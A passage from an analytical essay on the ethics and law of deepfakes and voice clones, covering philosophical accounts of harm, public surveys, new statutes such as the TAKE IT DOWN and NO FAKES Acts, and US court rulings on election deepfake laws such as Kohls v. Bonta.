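For the second step, de Ruiter draws on surgeons' debates about face transplants and on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies rather than having them. She also quotes women who discovered sexual deepfakes of themselves. One said she panicked at seeing her own face move and react, whereas a doctored photograph is static and often obviously false. Her account is useful evidence about the effect of realism, but another woman feared that people would believe the video, so the women's distress was not only about the fake itself.

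The fourth step causes trouble because people object to satire too. Jerry Falwell objected to *Hustler*'s parody, and most politicians would object to good satire. De Ruiter limits the right to "hyper-realistic" footage, and she considers the maker's intent and any deception as well as the subject's objection. Her limit protects cartoonists but leaves satirists who use realistic video exposed, even when every viewer knows it is satire. She would need a further argument for why realism matters so much when nobody is deceived.

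### Why realism might matter without belief

*A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, by the law professor Benjamin Sobel (2026), distinguishes records from depictions. A hidden-camera film is a record that reveals private facts, which is a reason to restrict it. That reason does not apply to a sexual deepfake, which is only a depiction. Sobel finds that the typical anti-deepfake law covers material that neither discloses anything true nor asserts anything false, so the material falls outside both privacy law and defamation law. He concludes that these laws address a separate wrong, the outrageous use of a person's image.

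But a cartoon can be just as outrageous as a video, and most of these laws don't cover cartoons. They typically require a photorealistic image of an identifiable person, according to a Jotwell review of Sobel's article (Jotwell is a site where law professors discuss new scholarship). If the laws are right to single out realistic images, those images must do some harm even when nobody believes they are real.

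A deepfake may change how viewers feel about the person it shows, even when they know it is fake. Goodyear cites research suggesting that people form lasting associations with someone from footage they do not trust, and Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers still judged a man by a confession they had been told was fake. Benn's explanation is that photographs, unlike drawings, make people feel close to whoever is in them, which is why many would prefer a faded photograph of Shakespeare to a fine portrait. A deepfake creates the same feeling with a scene the person was never in. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require comparing the same scene as a labelled deepfake and as a drawing.

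### Having to answer a fake

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, examine how a fake harms the person it shows. They describe a forum whose members casually ordered videos of particular actresses in particular scenes. They call this "virtual domination", because the point was to have power over a specific woman regardless of her will. The performers whose bodies appeared in the videos hadn't consented either.

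Rini and Cohen's second argument applies to people of any sex. It depends on the idea that choosing when to speak is valuable in itself, so forcing someone to speak wrongs her as a speaker, whatever happens afterwards. A widely shared fake can force its subject to deny it. They illustrate this with a legend in which Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. When an aide said nobody would believe it, Johnson answered that he just wanted to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen call the result "illocutionary harm", after the philosophers' term for what people do in speaking, such as promising or denying.

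Their own cases show that this harm predates deepfakes. Johnson used only a rumour. In 2016 someone cut a word from a video of the governor of Jakarta, making him seem to criticise the Koran, and he lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. A deepfake adds pictures that people can replay, but it puts the same pressure on the target to answer.

Proving that an imitation is fake may not help the person imitated much. Exposure could correct Xavier Alvarez's lie about his medal, but Franks and Waldman (2019) argue in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* that deepfakes inflict a harm to dignity that no reply can correct. Strangers can still watch a sexual video after the woman it depicts has proved it is fake.

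Goodyear uses his account of dignity to explain how the damage spreads. He borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to the stage. People choose what to show others, and their standing depends on maintaining that performance. A deepfake takes away that control, so its subject may lose her reputation, then feel ashamed and withdraw. One victim gave up writing. Goodyear thinks someone caught in a compromising photograph at least chose to do what it shows, whereas the subject of a deepfake made no such choice. He thinks most of the harm comes from distributing the image, while Kirkpatrick and Benn think making it is already a wrong.

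Reputation is an awkward basis for a lawsuit over sexual deepfakes. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* (2026) discusses judges who might dismiss such claims for fear of endorsing the view that sex disgraces a woman, although the loss of reputation is real. Benn has a related worry that calling a fake image of child abuse defamatory misdescribes what is wrong with it, because the image does not portray the child as depraved.

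### Do labels make it better?

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults to judge descriptions of deepfake videos. People rated sexual deepfakes made without consent as extremely harmful, and labelling them as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. Labelling made a large difference for other deepfakes, and people were much more forgiving of harmless content than of something discreditable, such as illegal drug use. In a follow-up, participants judged making and sharing a sexual deepfake to be as harmful as sharing a genuine intimate video without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

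The contrast between the two kinds of video suggests that people object to a fake drug video mainly because somebody might believe it, and to a fake sexual video for some other reason. However, the study is five years old, and it asked bystanders about videos they had only read about. A label might still reduce the practical damage, for example by persuading an employer to ignore a video, without making the video any less insulting.

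Later surveys found that people distinguish between acts as well as between videos. Fido, Rao and Harper (2022) found that people judged more leniently when the victim was a celebrity and when the maker kept the images to himself. Brigham and colleagues (2024) gave 315 Americans short scenarios and found strong disapproval of creating and sharing such images but more tolerance for seeking them out. So the public seems to agree with Goodyear that distribution makes things worse, and with Kirkpatrick that private creation is not innocent. None of these surveys compared a deepfake with a lookalike film or a realistic drawing, so they do not show that people disapprove because AI was used.

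### Lookalikes, montages and drawings

The philosophical accounts can be tested on matched cases. Suppose someone produces the same sexual scene of the same unwilling woman in different ways, each time labelling it as an imitation.

| Method | Uses her own photographs or recordings | Looks like a recording of her | Practical against a private person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing or caricature | Perhaps, as a reference | No | Yes, for someone who can draw |
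| Film with a lookalike actor | No | Partly | Hardly ever |
| Photomontage | Yes | Often, but it doesn't move | Yes, for someone with editing skill |
| Deepfake | Yes | Yes, including movement and speech | Yes, for anyone |

In 2008 *Hustler* made a pornographic parody with an actress who resembled Sarah Palin, then a candidate for vice-president. Palin had no say in it, so she lost some control over how people pictured her. On Kirkpatrick's account, the parody would still be less serious than a deepfake, because the performance was the actress's own. On Benn's account, the judgment would depend on how far the film counts as an image of Palin, since it resembled her but used no photograph of her. The actress also agreed to take part, unlike the performers whose bodies appear in deepfakes.

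Drawings are a harder case for Kirkpatrick's account. He says that a painter interprets the subject through his own skill, while an algorithm processes the subject's data, and that only the processing wrongs her. But a painter can copy a photograph closely enough to fool people, and a program can turn the same photograph into a crude cartoon. If using her data is what matters, the cartoon wrongs her and the painting does not, which seems backwards.

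The photomontage is the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI created a new wrong. It uses the woman's own picture to put her in a scene she did not choose, and it can look like a photograph. Every philosopher discussed here has reason to condemn it, and people were making such pictures with scissors long before computers. Kirkpatrick himself extends his account to secretly taken photographs and writes that "image violations are not new". He thinks the new part is how easily people can now commit them.

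As with cloned voices, the ease of making deepfakes puts private people at risk. Few schoolboys could have made a convincing montage of a classmate before AI. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* opens with high-school girls who find that boys have generated sexual images from their online photographs and shared them in group chats. Goodyear cites a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American high-school students reported some experience with deepfakes, though not all of these were sexual. Celebrities could expect sexual caricature before AI, but they had lawyers and a public platform to respond with. A fifteen-year-old has neither, and the people who see the picture are people she knows.

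### Performers and the dead

For performers, the dispute is usually about work and control rather than humiliation. In January 2024, the makers of the podcast *Dudesy* released an hour of new comedy in a copy of the voice of George Carlin, who died in 2008. The recording opened with a disclaimer that the voice was an impersonation, developed the way a human impressionist would develop one. Carlin's estate sued, and a spokeswoman for one of the hosts said that a person had written the script. In a settlement that April, the makers agreed to remove the recording.

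A comedian who performed the same script on stage in a Carlin voice would probably have wronged no one. The recording differs in two ways. It could compete with Carlin's own albums in a way that a night at a club could not, and its audience does not see anyone answerable for the jokes, as an impressionist's audience does. Both differences give Carlin's heirs reason to object, but the competition is the kind of commercial injury that Tom Waits suffered from a human singer.

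The makers of a 2021 documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used software to imitate his voice reading words he had written but never recorded, and they did not tell viewers. Bourdain's former wife objected that he had not agreed.

It is less clear that a dead person can lose anything, though a living relative may have a complaint. De Ruiter suggests asking the next of kin, who are best placed to judge what the person would have wanted. The Dalí museum in Florida got permission for its talking Salvador Dalí from the foundation that manages his estate. Robin Williams left instructions that barred commercial use of his image for 25 years after his death. Those instructions could not stop amateurs from making AI videos of him, and in October 2025 his daughter asked strangers to stop sending them to her.

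Sometimes the public has a stronger complaint than the person imitated. In *Deepfakes and Beyond*, Kozlovski (2025) asked a chatbot playing Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, what the Holocaust was. It called the Holocaust a tragic event that "we have worked hard to put behind us". We can object to this without caring about Himmler's control of his identity, because it misleads people about history. An actor with a bad script could mislead people in the same way.

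Living people can also give consent that is too broad to protect them. The law professor Jennifer Rothman, interviewed in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, has warned that a licence under the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, could let a person's replica appear in pornography without her being really aware of it. If consent is what separates a permissible replica from a wrongful one, as Benn and Kirkpatrick hold, a signature on a general licence is weak evidence of that consent.

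### What the new laws cover

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is genuine or a "digital forgery". A digital forgery is an image made with software, AI or other technological means that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. If the subject is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the subject is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

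The Act therefore covers a skilled photomontage as well as a deepfake. It does not cover a drawing or a crude collage, and it is doubtful whether it covers a film with a lookalike, which is an authentic recording of somebody else. Because the test applies to the image "as a whole", a defendant might argue that a prominent "fake" stamp makes it distinguishable from a real one. If judges agreed, a label would excuse the conduct, although respondents in Kugler and Pace's survey did not think it did.

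A person who makes a sexual deepfake but does not share it commits no offence under the Act. Kozlovski also points out that the Act does not cover other unauthorised copies, such as a chatbot that a man builds to resemble his former girlfriend so he can keep talking to her. The removal duty, by contrast, covers too much, and Goodyear criticises it for having no exception for images that the First Amendment protects.

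England and Wales have gone further on private images. Since February 2026 it has been an offence there to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. The offence applies even if the maker did not use AI or show the image to anyone, so it fits Kirkpatrick's and Benn's view that creating such an image is a wrong. The image must appear to be a photograph or film, so drawings remain lawful.

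The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act that summer, and it also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Because the AI Act regulates AI systems, the ban does not cover someone who makes the same picture by hand in an ordinary editing program. A 2024 directive applies whether or not the maker used AI. It requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to produce and publish, without consent, material that makes a person appear to engage in sexual activity, if the material is likely to cause serious harm.

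The app ban's narrow scope is easier to defend than the same scope would be in a law about images. Apps made to undress strangers have almost no honest uses, while editing programs have many, and a legislature could not sensibly ban those programs just because some people make montages. General-purpose generators such as Grok are harder to classify, because most requests to them are lawful and the same request can be a joke between friends or an attack on a classmate.

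## How have courts judged laws aimed at AI imitations?

Few people defend the images restricted by sexual deepfake laws as a contribution to public debate, but election deepfake laws restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Federal judges have blocked several of these election laws. The most detailed ruling came from a dispute over a campaign video that its maker called a parody.

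### A parody of Kamala Harris

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted one titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. It mixed genuine clips of Harris, then the US vice-president, with an AI copy of her voice that called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk, who owns X, shared it the same day without saying it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an "ad" like this one should be illegal.

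On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute them and AB 2655 to large online platforms. Kohls sued over both the same day.

AB 2839, which took effect immediately, barred people from distributing "materially deceptive" content in election communications if they knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The law defined such content as audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified digitally, so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. The ban applied only if the content showed a candidate saying or doing something they had not, in a way likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, or misrepresented officials or voting equipment in a way likely to undermine confidence in a result. It ran for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards.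 Anyone who saw or heard the content could sue for damages.

Satire was exempt only if it carried a label saying it had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". On a video, the label had to appear the whole time, in type at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. Kohls said a label that large would cover the whole picture in his video.

The law applied only to digitally produced content, whether or not the maker used AI. If Kohls had hired an impressionist and dubbed her voice over the advertisement with editing software, he would still have modified it digitally. She could have performed the same script on stage without a label.

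### The first ruling

On 2 October 2024, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2024). A preliminary injunction suspends a law while a case continues, and to get one Kohls had to show that he would probably win. Mendez called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The free-speech scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that the case was the first test of officials' efforts to police political deepfakes, and that the judge seemed very sceptical of restricting even knowing falsehoods in campaigns.

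California did not appeal against the injunction, according to a timeline kept by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). The satirical website The Babylon Bee and a blogger, Kelly Chang Rickert, had joined the case by the time Mendez gave his final judgment.

### Strict scrutiny, step by step

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its final judgment, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), on 29 August 2025. Both sides agreed that AB 2839 had to pass at least strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling aim and the least restrictive means. Mendez still explained why, and much of the later analysis relied on his reasons. The law singled out speech about elections. It discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that might hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. It also gave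 candidates and broadcasters easier terms than other speakers.

California argued that the law mostly covered defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez replied that it went well beyond both. A fraud plaintiff must show that they relied on the lie and lost something as a result, but AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". Defamation law protects reputation, while AB 2839 also covered harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects". It also let almost any viewer sue, though only the person defamed can sue for defamation.

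California satisfied the first half of strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling aim and that deepfakes threatened them. He cited the fake Biden calls that had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary.

California lost on the second half. Mendez held that a state may restrict speech only as a last resort, and that candidates could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or breach of copyright. The state could also have written a narrower law, paid for public education about AI, or relied on fact-checkers.

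A court normally strikes down a whole law on free-speech grounds only if its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. California also argued that AB 2839 passed this test because most of its uses would concern plain frauds on voters. Mendez answered that a law which discriminates by viewpoint does so every time anyone applies it, so its use against fraud could not save it.

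Mendez rejected the law's labeling requirement for satire too. The state may not normally force people to say things, and he wrote that a label that filled the screen would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague to follow. An AI video of a candidate promising open borders might repel some voters and please others, so its maker could not know whether it would harm her prospects. His order barred the state from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs but did not protect anyone else.

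Most of this reasoning would also apply to lies told without AI. Mendez cited a 2023 decision in which a federal appeals court ruled against a law on "derogatory reports" about candidates, a kind of law that long predates deepfakes. AB 2839 failed for a similar reason, as it punished speech that might damage a politician.

### The argument that corrections come too late

American courts usually expect people to answer false political speech with more speech. The California Attorney General's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) argued that this remedy fails against realistic deepfakes because they travel faster than corrections, partly through encrypted messages and private groups that officials cannot see. Close to an election, people may vote before they learn that a recording was false. The state's expert also said that deepfakes go on influencing people who know they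 are fake, so even a prompt correction cannot undo the damage.

Mendez relied on the plaintiffs' expert, who said that X's chatbot, Grok, and its Community Notes, which let users attach corrections to posts, were already correcting misinformation on a large scale. California had the burden of proving that such alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that it had offered no substantial evidence that they would.

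His answer deals with speed better than with stickiness. A note under a post is a kind of warning, and Clark and Lewandowsky found that warnings often fail to undo a deepfake's effect. But stickiness is a weak reason for a law aimed only at digital fakes, because written falsehoods stick too. The same reasoning would justify banning many ordinary political lies, and *Alvarez*, the case about the false medal, makes such a ban very hard to defend.

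The state's claim in its brief that labels could not undo the harm of a deepfake was also hard to reconcile with AB 2839, which allowed labelled satire and labelled deepfakes that candidates made of themselves. If labels don't work, those exemptions let harmful fakes through, and if they do, California could have required labels on deceptive fakes instead of banning them. Mendez had observed in 2024 that the law's own exemptions suggested a less restrictive approach.

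### Is AI satire just a new kind of cartoon?

Mendez treated AI video as the latest form of an old kind of speech. In 2024 he wrote that YouTube videos and posts on social media are "the newspaper advertisements and political cartoons of today". He quoted the passage in *Hustler v. Falwell* about an early cartoon showing George Washington as an ass. In 2025 he added that free-speech principles stay the same when technology changes, and cited Supreme Court rulings on video games and social media feeds.

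Elsewhere he acknowledged that AI might matter, describing AI-made satire as a problem that courts had not faced before. He accepted evidence that deepfakes can confuse people into not voting. In 2024 he said that fear of a digitally manipulated media landscape might be justified. He also thought at the time that a modest label could be constitutional, and he left in force a rule requiring sound recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between. In 2025 he struck down that rule too, because it applied only to candidates who imitated themselves.

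The most important difference is that no reasonable reader would have believed *Hustler*'s page about Jerry Falwell, while Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real. He attributed their mistake to AI that reproduced the politicians' voices. He used the confusion to show that the law covered satire, but did not treat it as a reason to protect the satire less.

California had an answer to this, because its definition copied the test from defamation law, which asks what a reasonable viewer would believe, even if a few people miss the joke. Mendez left out the statute's words "to a reasonable person" when he wrote that content need only "falsely appear" authentic in some respect. But the state had weakened its own position. In 2024 it argued that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, and at the 2025 hearing its lawyer would not say whether the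 law covered the video.

The ruling therefore strongly protects realistic parody that some people believe, at least where nobody has proved that it hurt anyone. It does not settle how a court should treat a deepfake that was made to deceive and deprived people of their votes. Mendez said that AB 2839 could constitutionally apply to cases like that, but he rejected the law because it also covered so much else.

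### The separate ruling on platforms

AB 2655 would have required large platforms to take down election deepfakes that users reported. The deadline was 72 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X and the video site Rumble joined the challenge to the law. Judge Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He relied on Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

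The ruling's legal basis had nothing to do with AI, since Section 230 would also have defeated a state law that made platforms remove deceptive recordings by human mimics. Congress could change the result by amending Section 230, whereas it could not override a First Amendment ruling by statute.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes the appeal as an attempt to revive AB 2655, and Kohls's lawyers also describe their reply as a defence of the ruling on that law. The two sides filed their main briefs between January and March 2026. The free-speech groups FIRE and TechFreedom supported the platforms and satirists in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026).

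### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Minnesota's law has lasted longer, mainly because judges have not ruled on the central question. The law, passed in 2023, makes it a crime to spread certain political deepfakes in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention or once voting has begun. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, sued in September 2024. A federal judge, Laura Provinzino, refused them an early injunction. She found that the law did not threaten Kohls enough to give him standing to sue, because it covered only fakes a reasonable person would believe and he labelled his videos as parody. She thought Franson had waited too long.

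The Minnesota court therefore found that the satirist's label placed him outside the state's law, while the California court found his label too small to meet that state's requirements.

X sued Minnesota over its deepfake law in 2025. The company told the AP that the law would criminalise harmless speech, including humour, and make platforms criminally liable. A judge paused X's constitutional claims while Kohls's appeal went ahead but let X argue that Section 230 overrode the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That argument succeeded in California, but Provinzino ruled on 2 December 2025 that X lacked standing to make it in Minnesota, as FindLaw explains. X amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the attorney general has again asked for dismissal,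 arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution.

Judges elsewhere have ruled much as Mendez did. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191, a 2024 law against "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. According to The Washington Times (2026), she concluded that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech. The Babylon Bee was again among the successful challengers.

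In the Montana case, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with altered photographs of candidates, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under a 2025 state law on deepfakes, and the official who enforces campaign rules opened an investigation. On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters blocked enforcement against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, an entry in a tracker of lawsuits over AI laws, she found that the restriction was based on content and viewpoint. She agreed that protecting elections was a compelling aim but held that the law was too broad.

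Someone with scissors and glue could have made those flyers in 1960. The flyers might still have misled voters about what the candidates stood for, and *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) describes the statute as a ban on using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position. Campaigns also often misrepresent their opponents' positions in plain text, and a ban limited to AI would have left the same accusation lawful in a headline.

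Courts have been slower to stop a law about sexual images. Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI, Musk's AI company, asked for an injunction three days before the ban took effect. The judge refused, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. That reason has little bearing on whether the ban is constitutional. xAI has appealed.

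### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

The Montana ruling could expose voters to more AI within weeks, according to Ambarian (2026) in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*. The lawyer Matthew Shapanka observed in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that the United States had no federal rule on AI in elections and that the states had reached no consensus.

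Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that about 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). These figures measure the use of AI, not impersonation. Some campaigns only replaced stock footage, while others went as far as fabricating a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

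### Could a narrower law survive?

Mendez suggested several narrower laws. A state could ban false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. It could punish false speech that leads to voter interference, coercion or intimidation. Or it could limit the right to sue to candidates who were harmed, as defamation law does.

A ban on false voting information would cover a fake message from an election official that gives the wrong polling day. It fits the Biden calls less well because their central falsehood was about who was speaking, and a speaker using his own voice may lawfully urge people to stay at home.

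Requiring proof of actual harm creates a different problem. Ballots are secret, so a candidate can rarely prove who stayed home because of a fake, and a court can't easily rerun the election. This is the main argument for a foreseeable-harm standard, under which a court asks whether serious harm was likely when the defendant released the fake. In *Liars* (2021), the law professor Cass Sunstein similarly argues that governments should be able to restrict falsehoods that threaten serious harm if no less restrictive measure would prevent it. Justice Breyer's opinion in *Alvarez* gives this approach some support, since he accepted laws against lies that are likely to cause harm.

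AB 2839 already used a foreseeable-harm standard. It covered content "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and Mendez found this both speculative and vague. But his example, the video about open borders, shows how hard it is to predict whether a message will make a politician less popular. It is much easier to predict whether a false notice about a polling station will keep people from voting. A foreseeable-harm law would therefore have a better chance in court if the only harm it covered was keeping people from voting.

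Other scholars focus on the false claim about the source of the speech. The law professor Rebecca Green argued in *Counterfeit Campaign Speech* (2019) that states could narrowly prohibit fabricated candidate speech meant to deceive voters. Blitz's account of deepfakes as forgeries supports a similar approach. Under a law modelled on forgery, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant presented the recording as genuine and intended voters to rely on it.

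Such a law would avoid two of the faults Mendez found in AB 2839. It would cover flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, so it would not favour a viewpoint, and nobody would have to predict a fake's effect on the polls. It would also not apply to satirists who wanted their audience to get the joke. The privacy group EPIC supported California in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), similarly comparing AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officials. Mendez noted, however, that EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

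Free-speech scholars object that even a narrow law would let officials judge political speech. Mendez cited an article in which Volokh accepts that a narrow rule on lies about election procedures might pose fewer problems, but argues that lies about campaigns and government officials should be immune from liability altogether. In 2024 Mendez also quoted Justice Alito's warning in his *Alvarez* dissent that, on some subjects, it is "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth."

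California responded to that worry in its brief by arguing that officials need not decide any contested question of politics or history, because a deepfake shows something the person indisputably did not do or say. This holds for a cloned voice reading an invented confession, but it is less clear for the Montana flyers. A candidate may never have posed with a pride flag, but readers could take the picture as a comment on how he votes, and the official who decides which reading is reasonable may belong to the other party.

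Requiring proof of intent would reduce that danger but not remove it. Anthony Novak went to jail over his parody page before a jury acquitted him, so even a defendant who wins can be jailed for a joke. The requirement could also leave unpunished some of the fakes that mislead the most people. Kohls put "parody" in the title of his video, but much of his audience saw it through Musk's post, and a prosecutor would have had to prove what Musk expected 100 million viewers to believe.

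## Should a rule name the technology or the harm?

A law modelled on forgery would apply whether a program or a mimic supplied the voice. Many recent rules apply only to AI or "computer-generated" copies. The choice affects whom victims can sue, what they have to prove and how quickly the rule goes out of date.

Four cases show how real rules differ. An impressionist imitates a singer on stage. An advertiser hires a singer to sound like a star. A swindler phones a company using a clone of its chief executive's voice. A comedian posts a realistic AI parody of a politician online.

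### Tennessee and the Elvis impersonators

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security, took effect in July 2024. It added voices to the names, photographs and likenesses that the state's right of publicity already protected. The Act defines a voice as a sound that people can readily attribute to a particular person, whether it contains the person's real voice or a "simulation" of it. Anyone who makes such a voice available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can be liable even if they don't use it to advertise anything.

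The music industry promoted Tennessee's ELVIS Act as a defence against AI, but the Act's definition of a voice doesn't mention computers. It therefore covers human sound-alikes, which California's statute did not when Bette Midler sued over one. Critics say it also covers Elvis impersonators, since a good one simulates a recognisable voice. The Act exempts satire, parody and commentary, but only as far as the First Amendment protects them, and a faithful tribute performance is not obviously any of these.

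The worry predates AI. In 1981 Elvis Presley's estate sued over an imitation concert called *The Big El Show*, and a federal judge in New Jersey found that the estate's right-of-publicity claim would probably succeed. He thought a show that merely copied another performer, however skilfully, had little creative content of its own. The company that manages Presley's estate now runs a contest for tribute artists, so it is unlikely to sue them all, but under a broad law they depend on its goodwill.

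Legislators can exempt human impersonators without mentioning AI. Nevada, where many Elvis impersonators work, exempts live performances that imitate a person from its publicity statute. But that exemption still depends on the method of imitation, because it applies to live performances. Rules written around a harm often name methods in their exceptions.

### A bill limited to computer-generated copies

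The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591) names the technology in its definition of a digital replica, a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers performances the person never gave and real ones whose fundamental character has been materially changed. Everyone, famous or not, would have the right to authorise the use of their digital replicas. Their heirs could keep the right for ten years, then renew it every five years while they were still using the voice or likeness in public, up to 70 years after the death.

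The NO FAKES bill would not cover stage impressionists or hired sound-alikes. If an advertiser hired a mimic to copy Tom Waits's voice, Waits would still have to rely on state law. The bill would override some state claims over digital replicas, but not those that state law already allowed by 2 January 2025, so Tennessee's ELVIS Act would still apply.

A defendant could not escape liability by disclosing the use of AI or stating that the replica was unauthorised. This suits a law that protects people's control over their identity, since a labelled replica still takes that control away. California's AB 2839 exempted satire only if it was labelled, because the law was meant to protect voters from being misled.

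The bill relies on exceptions instead of labels. It allows replicas in news reports and in documentary or biographical works, including partly fictionalised ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. It also allows fleeting uses and "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

The bill would do less about fraud than its supporters suggest. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and one of its sponsors, has presented it as a tool against online scams, but it restricts only replicas that somebody displays or transmits to the public. That includes a fake film star selling dental plans in an advertisement, but probably not a fake chief executive phoning one employee, which fraud law already covers.

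### Senator Cruz's objection

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a release from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. He argued that it might cover satire from publications such as The Onion, or the AI images that President Trump regularly shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays Politico's account. He told Blackburn he was happy to work with her but objected for now.

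The bill does exempt satire, so the objection is weak as a claim that a court would punish The Onion for an obvious joke. It is stronger against the bill's removal system. A platform would escape liability by taking down a replica as soon as practicable after receiving a valid complaint. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) puts this removal duty first in its account of the bill. A satirist who wanted the video back would have to sign a notarized statement and agree to the authority of a federal court. The platform could restore the video only after at least 14 days, and by then the news that prompted the joke might be forgotten.

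The bill offers satirists some protection. Anyone who knowingly files a false complaint would owe at least $25,000, and a complaint filed without considering the satire exception in good faith would count as false. The penalty may deter a politician with a careful lawyer, but it is less likely to help a student whose video is taken down and who cannot afford to sue.

Platforms also could not use Section 230 as a defence against claims under the bill, as they did to defeat California's rule for platforms in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The bill is classed as an intellectual property law, and Section 230 does not shield platforms from such laws.

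### Why the robocall law names artificial voices

Congress had a different reason for naming a technology in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act forbids calls to homes and mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the person called has agreed or an exemption applies. Congress was concerned with automated calling rather than imitation. Machines let telemarketers reach far more people than hired callers could, and Congress found that people regarded such calls as a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, whatever the message and whoever sent it.

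Because the restriction applies regardless of what a call says, it has survived court challenges better than laws on election deepfakes have. A federal appeals court upheld it in *Moser v. FCC* (1995). In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls collecting debts owed to the government, because it favoured one subject over others, but left the general restriction in place.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, applied it to AI. The FCC reasoned in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". According to JD Supra, callers may still use AI voices but need the same consent as for a recording. The ruling also ended the argument that software able to hold a conversation should count as a live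 human caller, according to LexBlog's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Robocalls Unlawful* (2024).

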